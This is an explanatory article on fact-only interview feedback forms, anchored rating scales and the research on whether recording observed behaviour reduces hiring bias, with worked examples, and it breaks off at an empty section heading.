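# Fact-only interview feedback forms and whether recording observed behaviour reduces hiring bias

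## What a fact-only interview form asks for and what counts as bias

A fact-only interview form is a feedback form on which an interviewer records what a job candidate said or did and leaves out evaluative adjectives such as "sharp" or "abrasive". Employers adopt such forms partly to create a record that others can check, and partly in the hope that hiring will depend less on a candidate's sex, race or likeness to the interviewer. In *Structured Interviews* (2008), a guide for federal agencies, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management advises interviewers to take notes on observable behaviour and spoken answers. The Public Service Commission of Canada's guide for federal managers, *Appointment processes* (2009), is more explicit that notes should contain what the applicant said or did and none of the interviewer's inferences or judgements.

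An invented case shows the difference. A software company is looking for someone to lead its customer support team, and the interviewer asks the candidate about a disagreement with a colleague. One write-up of her answer might read:

> Confident, bordering on arrogant. Not a great listener. Clearly bright, but I doubt she would fit in with the team.

Another write-up of the same five minutes might read:

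> The candidate wanted to delay a product launch by a week because 40 support tickets were open, but a colleague wanted to keep the date. She said, "I had the numbers, so there wasn't much to discuss." When I asked for the colleague's reasons, she said she didn't remember them. She twice began answering before I had finished the question. The launch was moved, and she said complaints were half those of the previous launch.

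A hiring manager who reads the adjectives learns that the interviewer did not warm to the candidate, but can't check anything without asking him what he remembers. With the behavioural version, a second interviewer who was in the room can confirm or correct the two interruptions, and a former employer can confirm the delay and the drop in complaints. The manager can compare the answer with another candidate's answer to the same question. The manager can also disagree with the interviewer about what the quoted sentence means, since some people will hear arrogance in it and others preparation. But the manager still can't tell whether the interviewer would have counted the interruptions of a candidate he liked.

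*Minimizing Legal Risk in Interview Documentation*, a training page from the hiring software vendor CodeSignal, suggests testing such notes by asking whether another reader could tell what the candidate did without the writer's interpretation. In its example, "Didn't like their energy" becomes a note that the candidate spoke quietly and gave no examples when asked about overcoming objections. The new note passes the test, but whether speaking quietly matters depends on the job.

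Official guidance differs on whether interviewers should record how applicants speak and behave. The Canadian commission wants notes on what applicants say rather than how they say it, except where the interview assesses something like oral communication or the applicant's conduct raises a question about suitability. The American guide tells interviewers to routinely document grammar, body language and other non-verbal factors. Koman and Mock (2022), in *Structured Interviews and Avoiding Bias*, training slides for the US Department of the Interior, rule out evaluative notes and any reference to a candidate's demographic characteristics. A remark about grammar would comply with the wording of that rule but could still reveal that English is the candidate's second language. Guidance also differs on how much to write. The Canadian commission wants notes as close to verbatim as possible, while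 the Missouri Office of Administration's *Interviewing Tools* allows key words and short phrases, provided they contain no judgement.

### Notes, scales and whole interviews

Advice to write down only facts usually comes with two other proposals: defining the points of the rating scale and standardising the whole interview. People who disagree about whether the advice works are often arguing about different proposals. Restricting what interviewers write changes the wording of the record, while defining the scale points changes what the ratings mean. An *anchored rating scale* has written examples or descriptions at some or all of its points. On the Canadian commission's sample scale for a question about a difference of opinion with a co-worker, an honest conversation that resolved the matter earns a 5 and telling the co-worker off earns a 1. Standardising the whole interview goes further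 and sets how the interview is conducted, starting with the questions.

An employer can do any of these without the others. An interviewer can chat freely and then write a factual note, or follow a script and then write "arrogant" in the comment box. In practice, employers tend to adopt them together. Google's *A guide to structured interviewing for better hiring practices* presents vetted questions, detailed records of answers, standard scoring rubrics and interviewer training as four aspects of one approach. If a company adopts all four and its ratings of women rise, that alone doesn't show whether the notes contributed.

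Forms also differ in who judges the candidate. On a strict form, the interviewer writes only facts, and somebody else, who may never have met the candidate, reads them and decides. On the common form, the interviewer writes the facts first and then gives a rating. The official guides describe the common form. Canadian interviewers use one booklet for notes and another for assessment. They refrain from assessing answers during the interview and rate each qualification independently soon afterwards, and the board then discusses the ratings and agrees on a single one. An American federal interviewer, who often works alone, reviews the notes as soon as the candidate leaves and links each rating to actual answers. HOOU's *Using the O R C E Method*, a teaching page on assessing people by observation, describes a similar sequence in which the observer writes only what can be seen or heard, then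 sorts the notes under the qualities of interest, and evaluates last.

An interviewer who can't use adjectives on a common form can still express an opinion through the score. A strict form leaves the score to a separate judge, although the interviewer still chooses which facts the judge sees. Google's practice is slightly closer to the strict form, since its interviewers record answers in enough detail for other evaluators to review them.

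Some forms that look similar also record impressions. easy.jobs' *Interview Feedback Template* (2026), from a recruitment software company, has a box for both facts and impressions and tells the interviewer to label which is which. The company warns, "Confusing them is how bias gets laundered into evidence". An employer could follow this labelling rule exactly and still hire on impressions.

### What makes an interview structured

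A *structured interview* is one in which the employer fixes the questions, the scoring or both in advance and keeps them the same for every candidate. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reviews at length the research literature these two dimensions come from. Michael Campion and two co-authors proposed the usual typology in 1997. It divides structure into 15 components, seven on the interview's content, mainly its questions, and eight on evaluation. Note-taking and anchored scales are separate components among the eight. *Who Is Conducting "Better" Employment Interviews?* (Roulin, Bourdage and Wingate, 2019) also lists descriptive notes separately from standardised evaluation.

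Levashina and colleagues also counted how often each component appeared in 104 interviews that researchers had described or tested in publications from 1997 to 2010:

| Component | Dimension | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Questions drawn from a job analysis | Content | 71% |
| Same questions for every candidate | Content | 74% |
| Limits on prompting and follow-up | Content | 27% |
| Better types of question | Content | 78% |
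| Longer interview or more questions | Content | 19% |
| Control of other information about the candidate | Content | 17% |
| No questions from the candidate until the end | Content | 6% |
| Rating each answer, or using several scales | Evaluation | 71% |
| Anchored rating scales | Evaluation | 66% |
| Detailed notes | Evaluation | 19% |
| Several interviewers | Evaluation | 45% |
| Same interviewers for all candidates | Evaluation | 13% |
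| No discussion of candidates between interviews | Evaluation | 4% |
| Interviewer training | Evaluation | 52% |
| Combining ratings by formula | Evaluation | 11% |

The average interview had about six components, so two studies of "structured interviews" may have little in common. Interviewers reportedly took detailed notes in fewer than one in five interviews, though the true figure may be higher because some publications probably left out components that were used. Detailed notes also need not be factual. A finding that structured interviews work well is therefore at best indirect evidence about a rule on adjectives.

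### What researchers mean by bias

*Differential treatment* means rating the same performance differently because of the candidate's group. An example would be a man giving the woman's support-team answer word for word and receiving a 4 instead of her 2 because he is a man. This is the main sense of "bias" when people ask whether a form reduces it. It is hard to observe because a researcher has to hold the performance constant, typically with actors, scripts or transcripts.

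A *group difference* is a gap between two groups' average ratings. It is easy to calculate, which helps to explain why so much research reports it. Researchers readily confuse it with bias. In their abstract, Levashina and colleagues list "reducing bias through structure" among their topics, but the matching section of the article is about reducing group differences in ratings. In a note to their results, they also interpret a gap in favour of women or minorities as showing that raters were biased towards those groups, which the averages cannot establish.

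*Halo* is the effect of a general impression on ratings of separate qualities. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management gives the example of an interviewer who raises a candidate's rating for problem solving because of a high rating for oral communication, regardless of how well the candidate solved problems. Halo can distort ratings even when all the candidates are of the same age, sex and race, and a form might reduce it without changing how interviewers treat women. It becomes part of differential treatment when the general impression depends on the candidate's group.

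*Similarity* between interviewer and candidate can also bias ratings. Both governments' guides list this as the "similar-to-me" error, in which an interviewer rates a candidate higher than the answers deserve because the two share a race, sex, age, background or outlook. If nearly all the interviewers belong to one group, this error will produce a difference in ratings between groups. With a mix of interviewers, the errors may cancel out in the group averages, but each candidate's rating still depends on who interviewed them.

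### Two numbers: d and validity

Researchers usually express a group difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Suppose men average 3.6 on a five-point scale, women average 3.4, and the standard deviation is 0.8. Then

d = (3.6 − 3.4) / 0.8 = 0.25.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 in 100 men score above the average woman. With no gap it would be 50.

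*Validity* is how well interview ratings predict later job performance, usually given as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means that the ratings have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Suppose an employer hires everyone it interviews, and the validity is .40. About 63 in 100 people in the top half of the ratings will then be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 in 100 people chosen at random.

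A falling d does not by itself show that bias is falling. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), quotes the American professional standards for testing, under which a group difference calls for closer scrutiny but does not in itself show that a test is biased. Groups may differ in schooling or experience, and their answers may differ as a result. NCME likens blaming the test to blaming a thermometer for global warming. The comparison suits a multiple-choice test better than an interview, where the instrument is a person who can see the candidate, but in both cases a group difference alone does not prove bias.

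Interviewers can also be biased when d is zero. Suppose the women in an applicant pool give better answers, worth 3.6 on average against the men's 3.4, and interviewers take 0.2 off every woman's rating. Both groups now average 3.4, so d is zero despite the differential treatment. A new form that stopped the deduction would create a gap of 0.2, and an employer who looked only at d would conclude that the form had introduced bias. Noise can also make d misleading. If a poorly designed form makes ratings more erratic, so that the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 0.8 to 1.0, d drops from 0.25 to 0.20 although the gap between men and women has not changed.

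Who reaches the interview also affects d. If an employer first screens applicants with a test that overlaps with what the interview measures, weak candidates from every group drop out, and those who remain are more alike than the original applicants were. Roth, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2002), in *Corrections for Range Restriction in Structured Interview Ethnic Group Differences*, corrected for this and got d values of .36 and .56 for two forms of a behavioural interview, well above what researchers had thought typical. A small d among finalists may therefore reflect the earlier screening more than the interviewers.

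Higher validity is no guarantee either. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, take up *predictive bias*, which exists when the equation that predicts performance from scores differs between groups. Their equation for groups that differ only in starting level is

performance = b₀ + b₁ × rating + b₂ × group,

where "group" is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. Put in some invented numbers: b₀ is 40, b₁ is 5, and interviewers take half a point off every woman's rating. A man with a rating of 3 will go on to score 55 for performance. A woman with the same 3 deserved 3.5 and will score 57.5, so b₂ is 2.5. Yet among the women the ratings put people in the right order, and among the men they do too, so the correlation within each group is just what it would have been without the deduction. Better questions might lift the interview's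 validity from .30 to .40 and leave the half-point exactly where it was.

The measure of job performance is often a supervisor's rating, which can also be biased. If supervisors share the interviewers' prejudice, prejudiced interview ratings will predict supervisors' ratings rather well.

### Direct tests and the neighbouring evidence

A direct test of the fact-only rule would keep the questions and the rating scale the same and vary only the instruction about what to write. To detect differential treatment, it would also need candidates from different groups who gave equivalent answers. Few studies come close to this. Levashina and colleagues organised their review around the eight topics that interview researchers had studied most since 1996, which included rating scales but not note-taking.

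Most of the evidence therefore comes from related research. Some experimenters have had people take notes, or list the behaviour they remembered, before giving a rating; others have varied the design of the rating scale. A larger body of experiments and pooled studies compares whole structured interviews with looser ones. Researchers have also analysed organisations' written evaluations, and have used field and natural experiments to see who gets hired when procedures change. Surveys, court records and case reports address whether interviewers fill in the forms as intended.

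## How behaviour-based forms and anchored rating scales are built

After an interviewer writes a factual note, someone still has to decide whether "I had the numbers, so there wasn't much to discuss" deserves a 2 or a 4. Employers write anchored rating scales so that different interviewers will make that decision the same way.

The *behaviourally anchored rating scale* (BARS) is the version that takes the most work to build. Its points are specific behaviours that experts have sorted and scored. In *Developing Behavior-Based Rating Scales for Performance Assessments*, Paul, Graef and Saathoff (2012) trace it to *Retranslation of Expectations*, a 1963 paper by psychologists Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall.

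### From incidents to anchors

A BARS is built from *critical incidents*, which are short accounts of something a worker did that turned out notably well or badly. Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994) describe the whole process in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* and count what they discarded. They wanted to rate supervisors already in post, but an employer would follow much the same steps to build scales for an interview.

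They began with seven four-hour workshops, at which 93 supervisors wrote down 841 incidents. The workshop leaders asked for what the person did, the background and the consequences. Three psychologists then grouped the incidents into areas of performance. Each worked alone on about the first 350 before they compared results. They revised the groups twice while sorting the rest and ended with 12. They also cut the number of incidents to 600, mostly by removing those that were illegible, nearly identical to others or too complicated to illustrate one thing.

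The next step, *retranslation*, is named after a check on translations in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language. A new group of 66 supervisors read definitions of the 12 areas and assigned incidents to them. An incident that readers assign to several different areas makes a poor anchor, because interviewers would presumably disagree about it too. The supervisors also rated how effective the behaviour was, from 1 (extremely ineffective) to 9 (extremely effective). At least 16 people judged each incident.

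An incident qualified only if at least half the judges put it in the same area and the standard deviation of their effectiveness ratings was no more than 1.333. With 16 judges, that limit keeps the standard error of the average rating (its typical sampling error) to at most 1.333/√16, or a third of a point. Of the 600 incidents, 421 met the first condition and 325 met both.

Some areas lost a far larger share of their incidents than others. Communicating with subordinates was the judges' most common choice for 65 incidents, and 38 of those survived. For resolving conflicts between employees, only 9 of 28 survived. Most of the conflict incidents passed the test of area, so the supervisors could recognise that they were about conflict, but they couldn't agree on whether the person involved had behaved well. Interviewers often ask about a disagreement with a colleague, and even experienced raters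 lack a common standard for judging such behaviour.

The 325 remaining examples also clustered at the extremes, with fewer than 3% having average ratings in the middle third of the scale. This is probably because people remember very good and very bad events better than ordinary ones. Sadacca and colleagues had to write most of the middle descriptions themselves, as statements halfway between good and bad.

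### One competency worked through

Suppose the software company from the earlier example wants a scale for "resolving disagreements", one of several competencies it needs in a support team leader. Ten experts sort and score the incidents using the Army's two rules. All the incidents and numbers here are invented.

| Incident | Experts choosing "resolving disagreements" | Average effectiveness (1–9) | Standard deviation | Result |
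|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the colleague for his reasons, then suggested launching for half the customers | 9 of 10 | 7.8 | 0.6 | Kept |
| Split the difference on the date without asking why the colleague wanted the earlier one | 7 of 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | Kept |
| Told the colleague the matter was closed and left the meeting | 9 of 10 | 1.9 | 0.7 | Kept |
| Took the dispute to the head of department without telling the colleague | 8 of 10 | 4.4 | 2.7 | Dropped |
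| Emailed both teams the number of open tickets on the eve of the meeting | 3 of 10 | 7.0 | 0.8 | Dropped |

The experts agree that the email was a good idea but disagree about which competency it illustrates. Four choose communicating clearly and three choose planning, so no competency gets half the votes. The trip to the head of department fails because the experts disagree about how good it was. Six find it underhand and rate it 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four find it sensible and rate it 7, 7, 8 and 8. Its average of 4.4 would place it near the middle of the scale, where no expert rated it. The company drops both incidents and places the other three on the scale at their average ratings.

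Agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, but that standard may not be a good one. If all ten experts had come up through the same sales department, they might all approve of behaviour that other people would find pushy. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) asks agencies to keep a record of everyone who helped to develop an interview, including their race, national origin and sex. With this record, an outsider can at least see who set the standard.

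Even a well-made BARS requires some guesswork from the interviewer. The support-team candidate did not walk out of a meeting, so her answer doesn't match the anchor at 1.9. Paul and colleagues explain that the rater has to decide whether the observed behaviour would lead one to expect behaviour like that on the scale, which is why the format was originally called a "behavioural expectation scale". They advise against it because people find this projection difficult. The format also fits poorly with a fact-only form, because predicting what a candidate would do elsewhere is the kind of inference that the form keeps out of the notes.

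Raters may not keep the areas separate even when the incidents have been sorted into them. Sadacca and colleagues tried out their final 13 scales on 53 Army supervisors. The ratings were so closely correlated that a factor analysis, which looks for the separate dimensions behind a set of scores, found only one. This may be because good supervisors are good at most things, but halo would produce the same pattern.

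### Cheaper ways to write anchors

The Army's workshops took more than 600 hours of supervisors' time by a rough count, and the psychologists' pay was an additional cost. An employer with 30 vacancies for 30 different jobs will not do this. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview Performance*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) looked for a cheaper source of incidents. Working for the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, they put interview questions to 68 people online and used the answers to build scales for 12 questions on four social skills. They judged the answers good enough. Almost anyone can describe a quarrel with a co-worker, but an employer hiring air traffic controllers would still need incidents from people who know the job.

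Borrowing a finished scale takes even less work. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974) reports on two large hospitals where pairs of supervisors rated nurses on Smith and Kendall's scale and on a simpler numbered one. Smith and Kendall's scale had taken much more preparation to develop, but raters using it agreed only slightly more and were only slightly more confident in their ratings.

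OPM's official guidance doesn't require the full BARS procedure. It recommends a panel of about six or seven experienced employees or supervisors. For each question, the members separately imagine how employees at each level of proficiency would answer, then discuss their examples and keep those they agree on. OPM recommends having a separate group sort critical incidents back into competencies when hypothetical questions are being written, but it doesn't require a new group to sort or score the anchors. The guide dates from 2008, and OPM still refers readers to it on its website.

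Google equates its "rubrics" with BARS, but describes them as examples of poor, borderline, solid and outstanding answers and doesn't mention retranslation. It says rubrics are hard to develop because somebody has to write them, test them and make sure that interviewers stick to them. Google also advises refreshing questions constantly so that candidates can't compare notes. When a question is replaced, its anchors must be too, which favours quick methods of writing them over careful ones. However, Google reports that ready-made questions, guides and rubrics save its interviewers an average of 40 minutes per interview.

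### Checklists, frequency scales and summaries

Paul and colleagues describe three other formats that ask about behaviour. The invented items below show each format, and a BARS, for the same competency.

| Format | What the rater marks | Item for "resolving disagreements" |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether a behaviour occurred | Asked for the colleague's reasons: yes or no |
| Behavioural observation scale | How often it occurred | Asks for the other person's reasons: 1 (never) to 5 (always) |
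| Behavioural summary scale | Which general description fits best | 5: Finds out the other person's reasons and looks for a solution that meets them |
| BARS | Which specific behaviour one would expect | 7.8: Asked the colleague for his reasons, then suggested launching for half the customers |

A checklist needs the least judgement, but a candidate who asked for the colleague's reasons and then ignored them gets the same tick as one who changed her plan because of them. The *behavioural observation scale*, which Gary Latham and two co-authors developed in 1979 for appraising foremen, rates how often someone does something. A manager who has worked with a foreman for a year can say how often he asks for other people's views, but an interviewer has heard about only one disagreement, perhaps two, so a rating of "always" means very little. The scale works better for behaviour that can recur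 within the interview, such as answering before the end of the question.

Paul and colleagues believe the summary scale is the format most people know. It doesn't require the projection that a BARS does, because a general description covers many particular acts. However, general descriptions tend to include evaluative words. When Sadacca and colleagues defined good and bad dealings with superiors and other units, they gave the example of a bad supervisor who is "rude, abrasive, and disrespectful". An employer that bans "abrasive" from the comment box could therefore still have the word on its rating scale.

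Assessment centres control the order of the rater's work as well as the wording. An assessment centre is a selection procedure in which several trained assessors watch candidates carry out simulated work tasks. The South African *Best practice guidelines for the use of the assessment centre method* (Meiring and Buckett, 2016) set out the sequence observe, record, classify, evaluate. Assessors take detailed or verbatim notes, or use behavioural checklists. They must finish observing and recording before they list examples under each competency on a structured form, and they rate only after that. On the HOOU teaching page, the second step is "recall" rather than "record", and observers note who did what, when and how intensely, to help them remember it later.

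An interviewer can follow the same sequence, but where an assessor watches a candidate deal with an angry customer, played by an actor, an interviewer mostly hears a candidate describe having dealt with one. An interviewer who writes down "Complaints were half those of the previous launch" has recorded what the candidate said, and somebody would have to check the claim to establish that it is true.

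### A completed form, field by field

This invented form records the support-team candidate's answer and uses the nine-point scale built above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Tell me about a time when you disagreed with a colleague about a decision. Follow-up: What were the colleague's reasons? |
| Record | Wanted to delay a launch by a week: 40 tickets open. Colleague wanted to keep the date. "I had the numbers, so there wasn't much to discuss." Didn't remember the colleague's reasons. Twice began answering before I had finished. Launch moved; says complaints were half those of the last one. |
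| Competency | Resolving disagreements |
| Rating | 2 |
| Reason for rating | Treated the matter as settled and couldn't give the other side of it. Closest to the anchor at 1.9. |
| Not observed | Coaching staff: we ran out of time before the question |

The question field includes the follow-up because a helpful prompt in effect makes the question easier. OPM advises employers to decide in advance how much probing to allow and which probes interviewers may use for each question. Researchers differ on how much to allow. Levashina and colleagues found 17 descriptions of how interviewers could probe in recent empirical studies. Eight allowed no probing, eight allowed limited or planned probing, and one allowed unlimited probing.

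The record is near-verbatim where the wording matters and brief elsewhere. It uses "says" to show that the drop in complaints is the candidate's claim, and it includes the good outcome as well as the unflattering quotation. An interviewer could have left out the outcome and still recorded only facts.

Printing the competency in advance stops an interviewer from deciding afterwards what the question was about. It also reveals evidence that has no clear place in the rating. The two early answers might be relevant to listening, but this scale has no anchor for them, so the interviewer recorded them and left them out of the reason.

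The interviewer may interpret the candidate's answers in the reason field. OPM wants interviewers to explain on the rating form how the answers apply to the competency and why they merit the rating. A hiring manager who objects to the 2 can then work out why. He may think the candidate said something else, or he may accept the record and think anyone with 40 open tickets was right to cut the discussion short.

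A "not observed" option separates missing evidence from bad evidence, which can change the result. Suppose a candidate earns 7 for two competencies and the interviewer never reaches the third. If the third is left out, the average is 7; if it is scored as 1, the average is 5. Official forms don't always include this option. OPM's sample form has only five boxes for each competency, numbered 1 to 5, and OPM explains that a low rating means the candidate did not show much of the competency in the interview, not that the candidate lacks it. In eCampusOntario's *6.6 Interview Assessment*, a chapter of an open textbook, the sample scale for a teamwork question gives a 1 to a candidate who can't provide a relevant example. This strictness keeps candidates from protecting their average by dodging a difficult question, but that reason doesn't apply when the interviewer never asked it. A form can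 handle both situations by reserving "not observed" for questions the interviewer skipped.

### Rules for filling in the form

Some employers tell interviewers to rate each answer before moving on to the next question. The rating then depends less on memory, and a strong last answer can't raise the score for a poor first one. The American and Canadian guides have interviewers wait until the interview is over, which lets them combine evidence on one competency from several answers and avoids the risk that the rating for one answer will affect how they hear the next. Meiring and Buckett accept both approaches in assessment centres, where assessors can rate every competency after each exercise or wait until a candidate has finished them all.

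Submitting ratings before any discussion is much less controversial. A junior interviewer who hears the department head call a candidate outstanding may find reasons to agree. OPM has panel members rate independently, discuss the reasons for any differences and then sign a separate group form with the agreed rating. If the employer keeps the individual forms, it can later see who changed their mind and in which direction. OPM is less clear about when the discussion should happen. In one place it has the panel discuss ratings after each candidate, and in another after members have rated all the candidates. Waiting until the end makes it easier to compare candidates with each other, which some advisers consider a mistake.

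In August 2026, SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, published *Build Consistent Hiring Decisions with Job Interview Rating Scales*. The article quotes two interviewer trainers, Lorna Erickson and Victoria Gates, who want interviewers to rate every candidate against the standard for the job rather than against a favourite. If two candidates both fall below the standard, an employer who only compares them will hire the better of two unsuitable people. Numerical ratings alone don't prevent this, because if nobody has defined a 3, one interviewer will use it for "acceptable" and another for "average". Erickson also tells interviewers to support their ratings in the debriefing meeting with evidence from candidates' answers rather than "I feel like", and Gates wants that meeting held soon after the interviews.

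Applied to written notes, Erickson's advice becomes a milder version of the fact-only rule, in which interviewers may use an adjective only if they give an instance. An interviewer who writes "abrupt", for example, has to add "twice began answering before I had finished". Readers can then judge whether the instance justifies the word, though having read the word, they may find it hard to look at the instance afresh. A strict fact-only form avoids that problem but leaves readers to guess what the interviewer concluded.

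### What designers still disagree about

Researchers have tested few of the choices involved in designing a scale. Levashina and colleagues found only four studies of anchored scales published between 1996 and their review, and list several basic questions as unanswered.

An anchor can quote a possible answer or describe a type of answer. An example of a quoted anchor is "My work ethic helped set the standard for others"; the descriptive version says that the candidate described modelling the desired behaviour. No list of quotations can cover everything a good candidate might say, and an interviewer in a hurry may reward candidates whose wording resembles the quotations. A description covers more answers but leaves the interviewer to decide what counts as "modelling". OPM combines the two and asks interviewers to treat the examples as a general guide.

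Another problem is that OPM's general definitions distinguish levels by how difficult a situation the candidate can handle and how much guidance they need. For interpersonal skills, calming an emotionally charged meeting with people from outside the organisation is an example of level 5, and staying courteous with an employee who is frustrated about a payroll problem is an example of level 3. Someone who has only worked at a payroll desk may have handled every complaint very well and still have no level 5 example to give. If an employer's past managers gave the difficult meetings mainly to men, this kind of scale could carry that difference into the next round of hiring, even if interviewers apply it faithfully.

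How many points a scale should have, and how many of them need anchors, is also unsettled. OPM asks for at least three levels and prefers five to seven. Paul and colleagues think more than five is usually too many, because raters can't make such fine distinctions. Google's four named levels have no midpoint, so an undecided interviewer has to lean one way. Levashina and colleagues expect scales with an anchor at every point to be more reliable and valid than partly anchored ones, because missing anchors leave interviewers more discretion, but they acknowledge that real answers often fall between anchors. Someone also has to write the middle anchors, and the Army's supervisors supplied almost no material for them.

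Long anchors cover more of what candidates might say, but interviewers have to search through them while the candidate is talking, and may stop using them. Levashina and colleagues mention that long anchors might also help by letting interviewers circle the matching text and take fewer notes. On a fact-only form this would be a drawback, because a later reader could see which anchor the interviewer chose but not what the candidate said to earn it.

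Finally, somebody has to combine the separate ratings into a recommendation. If the support-team candidate scores 2 for resolving disagreements, 7 for planning and 6 for technical knowledge, her average with equal weights is 5. If resolving disagreements counts double, her average is (2 × 2 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 4.25, and a company with a pass mark of 5 will turn her down. OPM recommends equal weights unless the employer has a clear, documented reason for others. An interviewer who gives an overall recommendation without a formula can weight the ratings differently for each candidate, overlooking one person's 2 but counting another's heavily, even if every rating is accurate.

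Assessment centres combine ratings either by a statistical rule or in a meeting of the assessors. In the US government, the new employee's future supervisor often conducts the interview. OPM notes that when supervisors use the interview to check candidates already rated by other methods, they typically don't score the answers. Without scores from the scale, the choice depends on the notes and how the supervisor interprets them.

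## Why recording behaviour might reduce bias and why it might not

A hiring judgement goes through six stages. The interviewer notices some of what the candidate says and does, remembers part of it, writes part of that down and scores it. Someone then weighs the scores and decides whom to hire. Bias can enter at every stage, but a rule about what interviewers may write directly affects only what they write down. Its supporters hope it will also influence the other stages.

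| Stage | How bias could affect the support-team candidate | What a fact-only form could change |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | The interviewer watches for abruptness in women and pays little attention to the drop in complaints | He may look for more evidence because he has to write some |
| Remembers | An hour later he recalls the interruptions but not the 40 open tickets | Notes preserve whatever he wrote down |
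| Writes | He writes "arrogant" | He has to write what she did |
| Scores | He gives her a 2 where a man would get a 4 | A colleague can compare the score with the notes |
| Weighs | After meeting her, he decides that listening matters more than planning | Nothing, unless the employer also fixes the weights |
| Decides | The hiring manager prefers a man with lower scores | A reviewer can ask which facts justify the choice |

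### One act described at four levels

The main theoretical argument against adjectives comes from the *linguistic category model*. Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, divided the words people use about each other into four levels, from concrete to abstract. The support-team candidate's early answer could appear in an interviewer's notes at any of them:

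| Level | How to recognise it | The same moment in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | Every instance shares a physical feature, as phoning always involves a phone | "She spoke before I had finished the question." |
| Interpretive action verb | Many different acts would count, and the word usually praises or blames | "She rushed me." |
| State verb | It refers to a thought or feeling with no clear beginning or end | "She dislikes being questioned." |
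| Adjective | It refers to a quality of the person | "She is arrogant." |

Semin and Fiedler tested whether people treat these levels differently. They drew 72 words at random from a list of common terms for describing people and put them into very short sentences. Eighty students at the University of Sussex each judged half of the words. The students thought that adjectives revealed the most about a person, implied the most lasting qualities and were the most likely to cause disagreement. They rated descriptive action verbs lowest on all three. A statistical procedure could assign 61 of the 72 words to the correct level from the ratings alone. With 40 more typical words and 20 other students, it got 39 right.

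The students considered state verbs even harder to verify than adjectives. A form that bans only adjectives would still allow "she dislikes being questioned", which only the candidate can confirm, and "she rushed me", which reads like an observation but contains a judgement. The model supports the stricter rule that interviewers should write what the candidate said or did.

Adjectives might also contribute to halo. In another of Semin and Fiedler's experiments, 90 students read about an extravert, an introvert or a Machiavellian and judged how likely this person was to show various behaviours and traits at a party, in a seminar or during a business deal. Other students rated how similar the words were in meaning. If people judge only from what they know about the person and the setting, similarity of meaning shouldn't matter much. The average correlation between similarity of meaning and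 the way the judgements went together was .05 for descriptive action verbs, .14 for interpretive verbs, .21 for state verbs and .39 for adjectives. Someone who has called a candidate arrogant may then find it natural to call her selfish, although she has done nothing selfish. Semin and Greenslade had earlier argued, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, that trait words cause much of this kind of distortion when people rate someone from memory.

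Semin and Fiedler add a more speculative argument about what happens when someone challenges a description. If a boy called Bob misses a day of school and hides the reason from his teacher, a person who says "Bob lied" will defend the claim by describing the event. A person who says "Bob is dishonest" can instead defend it with more adjectives of similar meaning, without ever mentioning the event. In a hiring meeting, a defence made of adjectives can sound convincing even when nobody has offered any evidence.

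The choice of level matters for bias because people tend to describe the good behaviour of their own group and the bad behaviour of other groups in more abstract words. This pattern is known as the *linguistic intergroup bias*, and Fiedler and colleagues (2003) take it as their starting point. Rubini and Menegatti (2013), in *Hindering women's career*, found a related difference between men and women in real selection reports. A form that keeps every description concrete should remove such differences from the text, though the writer's opinion may not change.

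None of these experiments involved hiring anyone. The closest evidence that wording affects a decision is about applicants. In *The impact of the wording of employment advertisements on students' inclination* (2010), advertisements that described the ideal candidate through behaviour instead of traits weakened the influence of gender-typed profiles on women's willingness to apply, but not on men's.

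A ban on adjectives could also discard good evidence along with prejudice. Semin and Fiedler point out that people who stored and reported only concrete acts would soon have more detail than they could remember. An interviewer who writes "arrogant" might be summarising 20 small signs that he had no time to write down. *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986) found that raters were more accurate after a delay than immediately after watching someone, possibly because their general impressions had kept more of the valid information than of the irrelevant detail.

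### Deciding in advance what counts as merit

A biased evaluator can describe two candidates accurately and still favour one of them by changing what the job requires. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, call this *casuistry*, the use of acceptable reasons to justify a choice made on unacceptable grounds. In six studies, participants made hiring or college admissions decisions that the candidates' gender or race could influence. They exaggerated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, relative to those of the competitors, and so appeared unbiased to themselves and to others.

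Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) studied the same problem with applicants for police chief, a job people associate with men. *Why so Few, Still?* (2022) reports that evaluators in their experiments considered education more important when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but made no such adjustment for women. Evaluators who believed they were more objective made more biased judgements. The bias disappeared when evaluators had to decide how important each criterion was before evaluating the candidates.

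For example, suppose a man scores 7 for planning and 4 for resolving disagreements, and a woman has the opposite scores. An evaluator who prefers the man could count planning double, which gives him (2 × 7 + 4) / 3 = 6 and her 5. If the scores were swapped, the evaluator could count resolving disagreements double instead, and the man would again win by 6 to 5. Either weighting would look reasonable on its own, so an employer could detect the pattern only by comparing the weights across many decisions.

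Telling people not to discriminate may make their explanations less reliable. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, participants making simulated hiring decisions discriminated by age but said expertise had mattered much more than age. When they saw an equal-opportunity statement, they claimed to have relied even more on expertise and even less on age. Interviewers who know a reviewer will read their forms might misreport their reasons in a similar way.

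This research supports Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy of fixing the criteria in advance, rather than fact-only forms. An employer can fix the criteria without changing what interviewers write. If the employer doesn't decide how much each criterion counts, a factual record could even help a biased evaluator by supplying true reasons to choose from. But *Why so Few, Still?* notes that search committees often struggle to write down exactly what they want, which makes the criteria hard to fix.

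### Impressions that form before the notes

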